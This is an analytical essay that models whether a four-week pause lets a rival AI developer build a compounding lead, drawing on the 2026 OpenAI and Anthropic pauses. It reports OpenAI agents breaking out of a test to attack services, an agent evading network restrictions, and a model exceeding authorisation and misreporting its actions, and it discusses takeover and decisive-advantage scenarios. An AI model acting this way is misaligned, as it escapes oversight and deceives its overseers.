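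The follower overtakes only if the leader's research is slower than the follower's own. In Gan's calibration, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's full speed at the same capability. Research speed in the model rises only with the square root of compute, so the leader could cut the share of its chips used for research from half to a little under 1% and still keep its lead. If the leader cut that share to 0.5%, the follower would pass it after about 20 months. A leader at the minimum share needed to keep its lead would have almost no time to react if something went wrong.

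### When acceleration beats copying

To combine Gan's model with the growth equation, we have to assume that copying closes the same share of a gap in the software level, measured in doublings, as of a gap on his capability index. Let G now be the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two software levels, and g the leader's growth rate. In the growth equation, a leader that is slightly ahead grows slightly faster than its follower, by (λ − β) × g × G. Copying closes the gap at δ × G, so for small gaps

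dG/dt = [(λ − β) × g − δ] × G

The gap widens when (λ − β) × g is larger than δ, and narrows when it is smaller.

With Chan and colleagues' values, λ − β is 0.39. A doubling time of 4.5 months means a growth rate of 1.85 a year, and multiplying the two gives an acceleration of 0.72 a year. All three diffusion rates in the table above are higher, so followers initially copy faster than the leader accelerates. But acceleration increases with the leader's pace, and it exceeds the lowest diffusion rate when the pace multiplier passes 1.2, the middle one at 2.2 and the highest at 3.9.

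The next table applies this to two developers with equal chips, one of which makes no progress for four weeks, then resumes its research and starts copying. The figures come from combining the two models and appear in neither paper.

| Leader's pace multiplier | Months since the leader started | Capability gap without copying | Gap at δ = 0.9 | Gap at δ = 1.6 | Gap at δ = 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
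| 1.06 | 0.9 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 2 | 8.3 | 1.3 | 1.17 | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 13.3 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.14 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 15.0 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.22 | 1.05 |
| 20 | 15.8 | 6.7 | 2.2 | 1.42 | 1.08 |

Copying helps the follower well past the point where the gap stops narrowing. At the middle rate, that point comes when the pace reaches 2.2 times the old pace, but at ten times the old pace the leader is only 22% ahead instead of three times ahead. By then the follower has had about a year of copying, and the steep part of the acceleration lasts only a few weeks.

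The thresholds depend on λ and β separately, not just on their ratio. If λ is 0.6, as Forethought assumes, and r stays the same, the thresholds rise to about 2.8, 5.1 and 9.1. If r is 1 or less, copying at any pace narrows a small gap.

A jump in pace at the moment of full automation would change the result much more. With Chan and colleagues' values, an eightfold jump would raise the left side of the condition to 5.8 a year, twice the highest diffusion rate. The equation's solution would also reach infinity in about two months. After a four-week pause, the follower would have only about five weeks left to copy, and copying at a constant rate would close between 8% and 24% of the gap.

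Forethought's median case is more favorable to the follower. The pace also jumps eightfold, but it barely accelerates afterwards, and the left side of the condition is only about 1 a year. Copying at the middle rate would then narrow the gap that the jump had opened, though halving it would take more than a year if the pace stayed the same.

### Whether the diffusion rate stays constant

In Gan's equation, copying removes the same share of a gap whether the follower is a year behind or a week behind. This assumption is doubtful for very short lags, because the follower needs time to notice the leader's advance, work out how it was done, and test it on its own systems. It may then need months to train a new model.

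Suppose that this takes four months. A follower that is a year behind can cut its lag to four months by copying everything. But a follower that is four weeks behind an identical rival would reach each advance through its own research after four weeks, three months before the copy was ready. Copying would not help it, so the gap would follow the column without copying, reaching 3.1 at ten times the old pace. Some knowledge spreads much faster. A former employee can explain a trick in an afternoon, and a follower may be able to apply it to an existing model within days. But the diffusion rates above come from estimates about leads of four to eight months, and they probably overstate how much copying helps after a four-week pause.

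Secrecy would slow copying further, because a leader that keeps each model to itself for some months leaves the follower only older models to distil. In Gan's equation, if the follower copies only from what the leader has released, the resting gap grows by the progress the leader makes during the delay. A three-month delay would turn a six-month lead into a nine-month one. If both sides' own research then runs three times as fast and δ doesn't change, the resting gap becomes 27 months of progress at the old pace, nine of which come from the delay. Under one of the AI Futures Project's proposals, companies could use a model for AI research only once it was about nine months old, so they would probably release most models to the public before their own researchers could use them.

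Even without secrecy, the capability gap grows if research speeds up while the diffusion rate stays constant. If both sides' own research triples in speed, the follower that was six months behind eventually settles at the same six-month lag, but that lag now equals 18 months of progress at the old pace. The diffusion rate would also have to triple to keep the gap at its old size.

Followers might copy somewhat faster as AI research is automated, because the systems that do the research can also read every published paper, reproduce results and guess at methods from a rival's product. If Chinese developers use American models in their research, as Anthropic complains, then a follower's own work speeds up whenever the leader releases something better. But copying also needs chips, and Anthropic expects that a developer with too few of them will be unable to distil effectively.

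| How the diffusion rate behaves | Pace at which the gap starts to widen, δ = 0.9 at the start | δ = 1.6 at the start | δ = 2.8 at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy halves it | at once | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| It stays constant | 1.2 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| It rises with the square root of the leader's pace | 1.5 | 4.9 | 15 |
| It rises in proportion to the leader's pace | never | never | never |

The table uses Chan and colleagues' values of λ and β. Nobody has measured which row is closest to the truth, and the choice of row matters about as much as the disagreement over the size of today's lead.

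### What the measured lags show

Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 analysis in which Epoch AI researchers estimated that open models, which anyone can download, were four months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was about three months. Anthropic estimates that American systems are at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, but calls such estimates uncertain. These figures are broadly consistent with the AI Futures Project's range of four to eight months.

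A lag of this kind is the time between the leader first reaching a score and a follower matching it. It doesn't reveal the diffusion rate, because it also depends on how much compute the follower has. Suppose a follower has half the leader's training compute and learns every new method immediately. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the follower can train an equal model about 3.6 months after the leader. If they cut it threefold a year, the follower needs about 7.6 months. A lag of four months could therefore reflect slow copying, or instant copying with fewer chips.

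Followers pay much less than the leader did for the same capability. Chan and colleagues quote an estimate that the price of running a model at a given level of capability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Better chips account for part of the drop, and better software for a substantial share. Such estimates measure the cost of repeating what a leader has already achieved, so they are much more relevant to how easily a follower can catch up than to how fast the frontier moves.

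The published lags also depend on what companies choose to release. They leave out models that a leader uses only internally, which makes the lag look shorter than it is. They can also overstate how far behind Chinese developers are, because these companies, as Anthropic notes, seem to be keeping their best models private too. Benchmark scores are also an imperfect measure, because a follower that trains on a rival's answers may copy its test results more easily than its ability to do new research, which is what drives the feedback loop.

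The measured lags also come from a period of roughly steady progress. With a doubling time of 4.5 months, a four-month lag means that the leader's software level is about 1.9 times the follower's. If the pace rose tenfold and the lag stayed at four months, the ratio would be more than 400. The existing data can't show whether the lag would shrink fast enough to prevent this.

Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening export controls and blocking distillation. Gan's equation gives some sense of how much leakage they would have to stop. Starting from the six-month lead, halving the diffusion rate doubles the resting gap to 12 months, and cutting the rate by three quarters raises it to 24. In the second case, the gap would take 21 months to grow halfway from 6 months to 24. Weakening the follower's own research through chip controls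 would widen the gap further, but by itself has less effect in this calibration. Gan finds that halving the diffusion rate adds 2.9 months to the time a halted leader stays ahead, while cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter adds 1.5.

### Openness and the speed of the whole field

Leaks change the speed of the whole field as well as the gaps between developers. Burtsev's reproduction number measures whether a small improvement grows or fades from one development cycle to the next, and he extends it to several developers. Each developer has one number for how strongly its improvements speed up its own research and another for how strongly they help each of the others. He shows that the group can accelerate even if none of its members would alone.

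Suppose two identical developers each have an own feedback of 0.8, so that their improvements would fade if they worked alone, and each one's improvements also feed into the other's research with a strength of 0.3. Progress that they share has a total feedback of 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, so it grows, while a difference between them has a feedback of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so it fades. If the developers are secretive instead, with an own feedback of 1.2 and a transfer of 0.05, the feedback is 1.25 for shared progress and 1.15 for the difference, so both grow. In this simple case, which ignores the waiting time between generations, a gap widens only if a developer's own feedback minus the transfer is greater than 1.

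Burtsev simulates larger versions of both situations, with three developers in each. In the closed version, the leading developer starts exactly at the threshold, little knowledge passes between developers, and their capabilities drift apart over successive cycles. In the open version, no developer could sustain acceleration alone, but knowledge flows freely. The first developer crosses two illustrative thresholds, for general and superhuman AI, 2.8 years apart in the open version and 6.1 years apart in the closed one, even though Burtsev gives the open group a fifth less research effort. He chose these settings to illustrate the mechanisms, not to forecast dates.

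If he is right about the mechanism, openness means a developer loses less by pausing briefly, but it also leaves everyone with less time. The AI Futures Project's own proposals face a version of this trade-off. They would require companies to use perhaps a quarter of their compute for safety research and publish the results. A company that slipped capability research into that quarter would be sharing the benefits with all its competitors, which removes most of the incentive to cheat. But any capability research that got through would reach every competitor at once. The group therefore suggests starting at about 5% of compute, which would do little harm even if companies used all of it for capabilities.

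## Whether a large but short-lived gap would be decisive

A follower that stays four weeks behind can do today whatever the leader could do four weeks ago. How much this limits the leader depends on how it wants to use its advantage. Some actions, such as finding a flaw in a rival's computer systems, require only a certain level of ability, and the leader has four weeks in which only it can take them. Others, such as running three times as many automated researchers as the rival, require being well ahead at the time. This kind of advantage can last much longer than four weeks, because the leader keeps improving while the follower catches up with its old level.

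### How a ceiling on software closes the gap

If software has a limit, the gap peaks and then closes, even if the follower copies nothing. In Forethought's simulation, r falls by the same amount each time the software level doubles, and it reaches zero at the limit. The table applies that rule to two identical developers, one of which makes no progress for the first four weeks after full automation. Progress starts at eight times the old pace, r starts at 1.2, and the limit is about 33 doublings away, a ten-billion-fold improvement. Davidson and Houlden simulate a single developer, so the gaps in the table are not their results.

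| Months since the leader started | Leader's average pace over the last four weeks | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| 2.7 | 9.0 | 6.8 |
| 6 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 12 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 24 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

The gap peaks a little under three months in, when it equals about eight months of progress at the old pace. The leader stays more than three times ahead for about six months after the follower starts. If the limit were only a millionfold improvement away, the bottom of Forethought's range, that period would shrink to about four months.

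A short delay then has a lasting effect only if the leader uses those months to gain something that outlasts its software lead, such as more chips or a way to stop its rival's research.

### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014). An actor has one when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Bostrom thought a project that reached strong superintelligence months before any other might have time to stop its rivals and become what he called a singleton, a single power that nobody can challenge.

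He also found it plausible that AI could go from human level to superintelligence in days or weeks. If the transition took two weeks, the leader would finish before a developer four weeks behind had started. In Forethought's median case, the transition takes many months, so both developers would go through most of it at the same time.

Nick Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" means a lead large enough for world domination, which is a very high bar. According to *counter considerations on ai arms races*, a post on the forum LessWrong, people who argue for racing seldom use the term. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes of "robust military superiority" instead. A country could have that without being able to conquer the world, so a smaller lead might be enough to achieve it.

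In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that a single project could gain such an advantage even if AI progress were gradual and many projects shared in it. He started from AI researcher Paul Christiano's forecast that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times as fast.

Kokotajlo, who said he was not a historian, thought that several times in the past 300 years, a 30-year lead would have let one country defeat the rest of the world. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of beating the entire world of 1910. If progress ran 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of between three years and about four months would equal a 30-year lead at the historical pace. He put the chance that one project would gain the ability to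 take over the world at 30% or more.

By the same conversion, four weeks would be worth 30 years only if progress ran about 390 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, nearly four times the top of Christiano's range. Kokotajlo's scenario ends with a six-month lead, which he equates to 15 to 150 years. At 10 to 100 times the speed of the Industrial Revolution, six months would be worth 5 to 50 years, and it would reach 30 years only if progress ran at least 60 times as fast.

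Kokotajlo was answering sceptics who expected rivals to stay close. They argued that sudden jumps in technology are very rare, that no project can innovate faster than the rest of the world combined, and that weaker powers would form coalitions against the leader. He replied that a leader doesn't have to out-innovate everyone, because it can use every public idea as well as its own secret ones and so knows more than any single rival. He also expected secrets to leak more slowly from one company than they had from whole economies. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb.

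He later withdrew the central part of this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He wrote that he had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. When everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay one year ahead. He compared the projects to two identical cars that accelerate up a motorway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they are still three seconds apart at the top. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the lead in time shrinks greatly.

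Kokotajlo still thought that a lead of about four months to three years would probably be enough for a decisive advantage at those speeds. He also thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a multi-year acceleration would probably gain such an advantage. Christiano had agreed that a major country could pull ahead and win a war easily, but he doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo answered that a company might use AI-enhanced lobbying to take over a government from within, without fighting it.

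This exchange left open whether a decisive advantage depends on the time lag or on the capability gap. A commenter suggested that the gap in ideas was what mattered, and Kokotajlo replied "maybe" and said that a model built on that would probably be better than his. If the gap is what matters, a four-week delay becomes more serious as research speeds up. When research runs at a steady ten times the old pace, a four-week delay equals about nine months of software progress at the old pace. We can only guess whether nine months of AI progress is worth more or less than 30 years of nineteenth-century engineering. The historical cases can't settle it, because they measure progress in whole economies and armed forces.

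### Ways to lock in a short lead

A leader with a few weeks' advantage could try to make it permanent. The essay *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* sorts possible routes to such an advantage and compares how long an actor would need to control the superintelligence for each one and what materials it would require. For example, a nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium or plutonium, while a cyberweapon requires only a computer.

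Attacks on a rival's computer systems are therefore the route that best fits into four weeks. Chan and colleagues name cyberspace as an area where a state might turn a modest lead into a decisive one, although they do not say how long the lead would have to be. An attack that stops the follower's research lengthens the time lag by as long as the research stops, so a one-week outage turns a four-week lag into a five-week lag. If the leader could cause a one-week outage every four weeks, the lag would reach 17 weeks after a year.

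For such an attack to work, the leader needs access to the follower's systems and has to keep finding new ways in after the follower closes the old ones. The follower would defend itself with AI only four weeks older than the leader's. Chan and colleagues expect that in largely digital areas such as cybersecurity, attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI systems. The follower could also disconnect its research computers from outside networks, and it might retaliate. There is no published estimate of how many weeks such an attack would take to prepare.

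New physical weapons are much less likely to be developed and built within a short lead. Chan and colleagues point out that even superhuman systems might not speed up technology very much, because people would still have to run experiments and set up supply chains for specialised materials. A leader might design a weapon in four weeks, but it would have to build enough units to matter before its rival had the same designs.

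Rivals might also act first. Chan and colleagues worry that the prospect of a decisive lead could prompt other states to take or threaten pre-emptive action. A state four weeks behind would have very little time to notice the gap, decide what to do and act before the leader used its advantage, especially if the leader uses its best systems only internally. But a short lead is also easy to erase, since sabotage that stopped the leader's research for four weeks would bring the two sides level. A rival that misjudged the length of a lead could attack even if the lead was too short to be decisive.

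Buying up chips could preserve an advantage after the software gap has closed. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, a commentary on a 2025 proposal for deterring rival AI projects, argues that if AI can do most work, how much AI a country can run will matter to its economy as labour does today. In the earlier example with r below 1, a developer with 20% more chips eventually had software about 1.5 times as good as its rival's, whichever had paused.

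New capacity takes far longer than four weeks to build, however. Sources collected in a 2026 report by RAND researcher Tobias Sytsma give 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre. A leader that needed capacity sooner could only buy existing chips or take over other companies' orders. It would need the money at once, and sellers willing to deal with it rather than its rivals.

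Extra revenue accumulates slowly too. If the leader earns twice as much as its rival for four weeks and the same amount for the rest of the year, its revenue for the year is only about 8% higher. If customers stayed with the leader and it earned twice as much for the six months in which its software was more than three times as good, the difference would be 50%, which could buy a substantial number of chips. The leader would therefore need customers who were slow to switch back once the follower offered something similar.

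### RAND's model of a self-reinforcing economic lead

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) works out when extra income, wider use of AI and more hardware would make a lead grow on its own. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a situation in which these feedbacks widen an initial lead so much that nothing the follower could realistically do would restore the balance in time. This definition concerns income, and Sytsma does not claim that a richer country could force others to obey it.

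The model has a leading and a following group of countries, and it tracks three gaps between them:

- Q is the gap in technology quality, meaning how productive each side's AI makes the work it does.
- Z is the gap in deployment, meaning how widely each side uses AI in its economy.
- H is the gap in the hardware available to run AI.

All three are natural logarithms of ratios, so a gap of 0.1 means that the leader is about 10.5% ahead. The letters for the rates below differ from Sytsma's, which would clash with λ and β. Once the head start is over, the gaps change as follows:

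dQ/dt = f_Q × Q + m × (the smaller of Z and H)

dZ/dt = f_Z × Z + n × Q − b × (Z − H, if Z is larger than H)

dH/dt = f_H × H + w × (the income gap)

Each f measures how a gap affects its own growth. If f is negative, the gap closes over time as followers catch up by imitation, and if it is positive, the gap feeds its own growth. The other parameters measure how much a side learns from using AI widely (m), how strongly better technology encourages wider use (n), how much extra income goes into hardware (w), and how strongly hardware holds deployment back when deployment outruns the available chips (b). If investors respond quickly, the income gap is the sum of the technology and deployment gaps, or of the technology and hardware gaps when chips are the limit. A version with a slower investor response adds a gap in ordinary capital.

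When there is plenty of hardware, a small lead fades only if both of these hold:

f_Q + f_Z < 0 and f_Q × f_Z > m × n

Sytsma assumes that f_Z is always negative. f_Q is positive when better AI directly speeds up the leader's further progress, as in an intelligence explosion. The product on the left of the second condition is then negative, so the condition fails and the lead grows.

A lead can also grow when f_Q is negative. If f_Q and f_Z are both −0.2, each gap would close by itself, and their product is 0.04. The lead still grows if the product of m and n is above 0.04, as it is when both are 0.3. Sytsma calls this the deployment flywheel, in which wider use gives the leader experience, the experience improves its AI, and better AI encourages wider use.

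When hardware is scarce, the lead can grow through reinvestment instead. With quick investment, the condition is

m × w > f_Q × (f_H + w)

If f_Q and f_H are both −0.2 and w is 0.05, the lead grows if m is above 0.6. If the leader puts twice as much of its extra income into hardware, w is 0.1 and the lead grows if m is above 0.2. A chip shortage therefore doesn't necessarily protect the follower, because the richer side can afford to relieve its own shortage first.

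### Where the feedback rate comes from

Sytsma lets f_Q vary from −0.30 to 0.50 a year. The negative end comes from studies of how fast past research loses value, usually about 15% a year. At −0.30, a technology gap halves in about 2.3 years. Gan's model for American and Chinese AI implies faster diffusion, at rates from 0.9 to 2.8 a year. Technology probably spreads more slowly across a whole economy than methods for training AI do, but Sytsma's range leaves out the fast copying that could matter most to a rival a few weeks behind.

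Nothing in history provides the positive end, so Sytsma builds it from Forethought's work on the software intelligence explosion in four steps:

- If software doubles every six months, its growth rate is about 1.4 a year.
- Full automation makes progress four times as fast, which adds three times the old rate.
- Half of software progress counts towards technology quality.
- A quarter of the speed-up remains as a gap after the follower has copied what it can.

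Multiplying these gives about 0.53 (0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4), which Sytsma rounds down to 0.5. The half and the quarter are assumptions, and the result is proportional to each. If an eighth of the speed-up remained instead of a quarter, the upper value would be about 0.26.

The calculation also doesn't match how the model uses f_Q. It gives the speed at which the gap would widen if only the leader had automated its research, which is 0.53 a year whatever the size of the gap. In the model, f_Q is multiplied by the gap, Q, so the two agree only when Q is 1, which means that the leader is already 2.7 times ahead. When Q is 0.1, the gap widens by 0.05 a year in the model, a tenth of what the calculation implies. The calculation by itself suggests that four weeks of automated research, while the rival had none, would open a gap of about 4%.

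### How often leads grew in the simulations

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years each time. Each run began with a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, during which the leader gained in all three areas at random rates between 0 and 1 a year. At the middle of that range, a three-month head start puts the leader about 13% ahead in each area. The head start then faded. Sytsma picked most of the other values at random, with every value in a range equally likely, and used quick investment in half of the runs and slow investment in the other half. Sytsma counted how many runs reached a hundredfold income gap by year 20, which would take a growth difference of about 26 percentage points a year.

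| Head start | Lead fades, quick investment | Lead fades, slow investment | Hundredfold gap, quick investment | Hundredfold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 20% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 20% | 62% | 58% |

The lead faded in about a fifth of the runs and grew in the rest, however long the head start was. In the runs where it grew but stayed below a hundredfold, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. A longer head start made an extreme gap more common, mostly because a leader with a small head start had further to go to reach one.

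These shares depend heavily on the range for f_Q. A positive f_Q makes the lead grow in every version of the model, and five eighths of the range from −0.30 to 0.50 is positive, so the choice of range alone made the lead grow in at least about 62% of the runs. When f_Q was negative, the lead grew in a little under half of the runs. Neither figure is the probability that a real lead would grow, and Sytsma presents the results as a map of possible outcomes, not a forecast.

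Almost all the hundredfold gaps came from self-reinforcing technology. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive f_Q, 80 depended on reinvestment in hardware, and two depended on the deployment flywheel alone. As deployment grows, chips usually run short, and reinvestment then becomes the main source of growth.

In a shorter article also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma reports that the median run with self-reinforcing technology took about 10 years to reach a hundredfold gap, and the fastest took about three. Without self-reinforcing technology, the median was 14.5 years. Sytsma adds that a country can match its rival's AI models and still fall behind economically if it lags in deployment and data centres.

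### Acting early and acting late

Sytsma also simulated what a follower could do once the leader's income first reached five times its own. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its expansion of hardware. Under "ecosystem containment", it tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, for example through technical standards and rules on government purchasing. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20.

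| Strength of the policy | Denial, self-reinforcing technology | Containment, self-reinforcing technology | Denial, other runs | Containment, other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3% | 0.3% | 30% | 10% |
| Medium | 6% | 0.6% | 68% | 15% |
| Strong | 12% | 0.8% | 93% | 19% |

When technology reinforces itself, these policies address the effects of the lead but not its main cause. Even strong denial delayed a hundredfold gap by only a little over a year on average. When the follower acted earlier, strong denial succeeded in about a quarter of these runs, twice as often as when it acted at a fivefold gap. The "other runs" columns are based on only about 80 runs.

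Sytsma concludes that acting early usually matters more than acting forcefully. In these simulations, though, acting "late" means acting when the leader is already five times as rich, and a four-week delay would not quickly produce a gap that large.

### What the model implies for four weeks

The shortest head start in the simulations is three months, more than three times as long as the four-week delay considered here. At the middle rate, a four-week head start would put the leader about 4% ahead in each area.

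A lead of that size takes a long time to become extreme. Even at the highest feedback rate, 0.5 a year, a technology gap of 0.1 takes about 7.7 years to become a hundredfold gap, if we ignore the other channels. At 0.25 a year, the middle of the positive range, it takes more than 15 years. In that time, the follower could change its policies, receive help from allies or adopt a better technology. Sytsma's model leaves out alliances and other countries' responses, and it keeps every rate constant for 20 years.

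The constant rates are also the main reason the model can't rule out the case for compounding. In the growth equation with Chan and colleagues' values, the equivalent rate rises from 0.72 a year to about 7 when research runs at ten times the old pace, far outside Sytsma's range. If it stayed at 7, a log gap of 0.1 would become a hundredfold software gap in a little over six months. But in Forethought's median case, the rate is only about 1 a year after the initial jump, so the same growth would take nearly four years, and progress would have slowed long before then.

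Sytsma's rates may also overstate the danger because they don't assume that followers catch up faster as the gap grows. Sytsma suggests adding this assumption in a footnote, which would make the gap settle at a very large but finite size instead of growing forever.

The model can also show how a pause affects a developer that is already ahead. Suppose a leader with a three-month head start gives up four weeks of it. It is still ahead, so if the lead was going to grow, it still grows, but from a smaller starting point. At the highest feedback rate, the leader reaches any given gap about nine months later than it would have without pausing, and at half that rate about a year and a half later. A leader that was only three weeks ahead would fall one week behind, and its rival's lead would grow instead.

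## What the pauses and changes of lead in 2026 show

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI twice stopped training its most advanced models, and Anthropic stopped some of its own training. OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total, close to the four-week delay used in the calculations so far. The companies' pauses are the nearest thing to a real test of the effect of a short delay, although both companies stopped only part of their research and people still did much of the research.

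### What the companies stopped

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped its most advanced models from doing any research task that involved running code or using tools with internet access. It then checked each kind of work separately before letting that work resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release.

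| What the company stopped | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models intended for release | After the July attack, announced 18 August | Two weeks |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Restarted 28 August | More than two weeks |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments and external cybersecurity evaluations | Announced 31 August | Several weeks |
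| OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, cancelled in late September | Never released |

The start and end of the first pause are both hard to date. OpenAI did not answer questions about when it began, Shepparton News reported. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the date the largest run restarted, but the company was still holding back some small experimental runs on 1 September.

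In mid-August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios noted in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI might end up on different release schedules. About two weeks later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic disclosed its own partial pause. The two pauses probably overlapped, which makes it even harder to tell what either company lost to the other.

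The September pause began when an agent in training got round the network restrictions meant to keep it off the internet and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, linked the pause to other incidents that OpenAI had disclosed hours before announcing the pause. But ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI later said it had restarted on 1 October after 11 days, which puts the start of the pause on the day of the escape. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems and repaired the flaws they found.

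OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra for a different reason. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) reports that the model went beyond what users had authorised in tests and sometimes misreported what it had done. *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* (Digital Trends) reports that the company kept refining the underlying model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

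### Whether a rival gained

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of what any rival gained from these pauses, and the effect would be hard to detect. If software doubles every 4.5 months, 25 days without progress would have left OpenAI's software level about 12% lower than it would otherwise have been, a difference of less than one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI must have lost less than that, because much of its research continued. It says that meeting its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figures for the delay.

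Release dates are easier to observe. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two weeks after announcing the first pause. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company had built it with its largest training run. GPT-6.2 Astra came out two and a half to seven weeks after OpenAI would have released GPT-6.1, depending on which day in October it had planned for.

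The new model does not seem to have fallen behind. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), a Russian-language summary of the announcement, reports that by OpenAI's own scores the model beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5% on a test of multistep professional work and cost a twentieth as much. But the October delay may still have hurt OpenAI, even if it was ahead in November. Some customers may have chosen a rival in the meantime, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how good its models would have been without the pauses. If a rival had taken first place during the 11 days in September, that would also have shown little about the pause's effect, because the rival would have done most of the training before the pause began.

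The safeguards OpenAI added could delay research more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses extra compute equal to roughly 20% of the compute being monitored. A developer that ran all its automated researchers under such monitoring would get a sixth less work from the same chips. With λ at 0.6, research would take about 12% longer at every software level, which adds about six weeks to every year of work. If the monitoring covered half of the compute, the delay would be about three weeks a year. Unlike a pause, the monitoring would keep delaying research for as long as it ran, although a rival that had to install similar monitoring would lose the same time.

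### A few weeks against ordinary turnover

Epoch AI's record of the frontier shows 17 changes of lead between February 2024 and June 2026. The median leader held first place for about seven weeks, so OpenAI's 25 days were about half that. At this pace, a developer that releases a model four weeks late has roughly an even chance of seeing the lead change during the delay.

Developers therefore commonly lost first place for a few weeks even when nobody paused. Two developers whose research advances in step will keep swapping the lead if they release models at different times, so the seven weeks don't measure the time lag between the developers' research. The record also ends in June, before the first pause.

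Gaps between developers would be small at this stage even if leads compound later, so frequent changes of lead don't count against the case for compounding. If the doubling time is 4.5 months, a developer seven weeks ahead has a software level only about 1.3 times its rival's. If progress were steadily ten times as fast, the same seven-week lead would make it about 12 times as high. With Chan and colleagues' values, the growth equation reaches ten times the starting pace only after more than a year of full automation, and in 2026 people still supervised the research at every company.

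The September pause would also have set research back much further under full automation. OpenAI stopped its most capable models from using tools, which automated researchers rely on to write code, run it and launch experiments. In 2026, OpenAI's staff could keep working without those models, but a fully automated developer that gave the same order would stop nearly all its research. If its research ran at ten times the old pace, an 11-day stop would lose about three and a half months of progress at the old pace.

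OpenAI is getting closer to that position. It rates GPT-6.2 Astra as its first public model with a "high" ability to speed up AI development, and Condon reports that it expects to have to "hit pause" again. If it lost 25 days every quarter, it would lose about 14 weeks a year, which would set it back much further than any single pause in 2026 did.

### How developers and governments use the argument

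In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes. It was concerned about what would happen if one developer stopped to add safety measures while others carried on. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

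How often Anthropic would pause depends on what "significant" means. If it means a lead of much more than seven weeks, measured by released models, the condition would rarely have been met since 2024. But if research speeds up as the growth equation describes, what matters is how long the pause is compared with the time lag. A leader seven weeks ahead of an identical rival can stop for four weeks and still be three weeks ahead, however fast research is moving. If the rival depends on copying, the leader can stop for longer. In Gan's worked example, a leader six months ahead could stop for twelve months. Compounding makes a pause dangerous mainly for a developer that is level with its rival or does not know how far ahead it is.

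President Trump told reporters in September that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and meant to stay there, so it was not going to be "putting on brakes."

That month, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress between companies, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Outside evaluators can find problems, but having them there doesn't by itself slow research. The steps that would slow it need other companies and governments to agree, so Amodei's proposal avoids the risk that worried Anthropic in February.

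More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for such a slowdown. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in front.

### Racing for a small advantage

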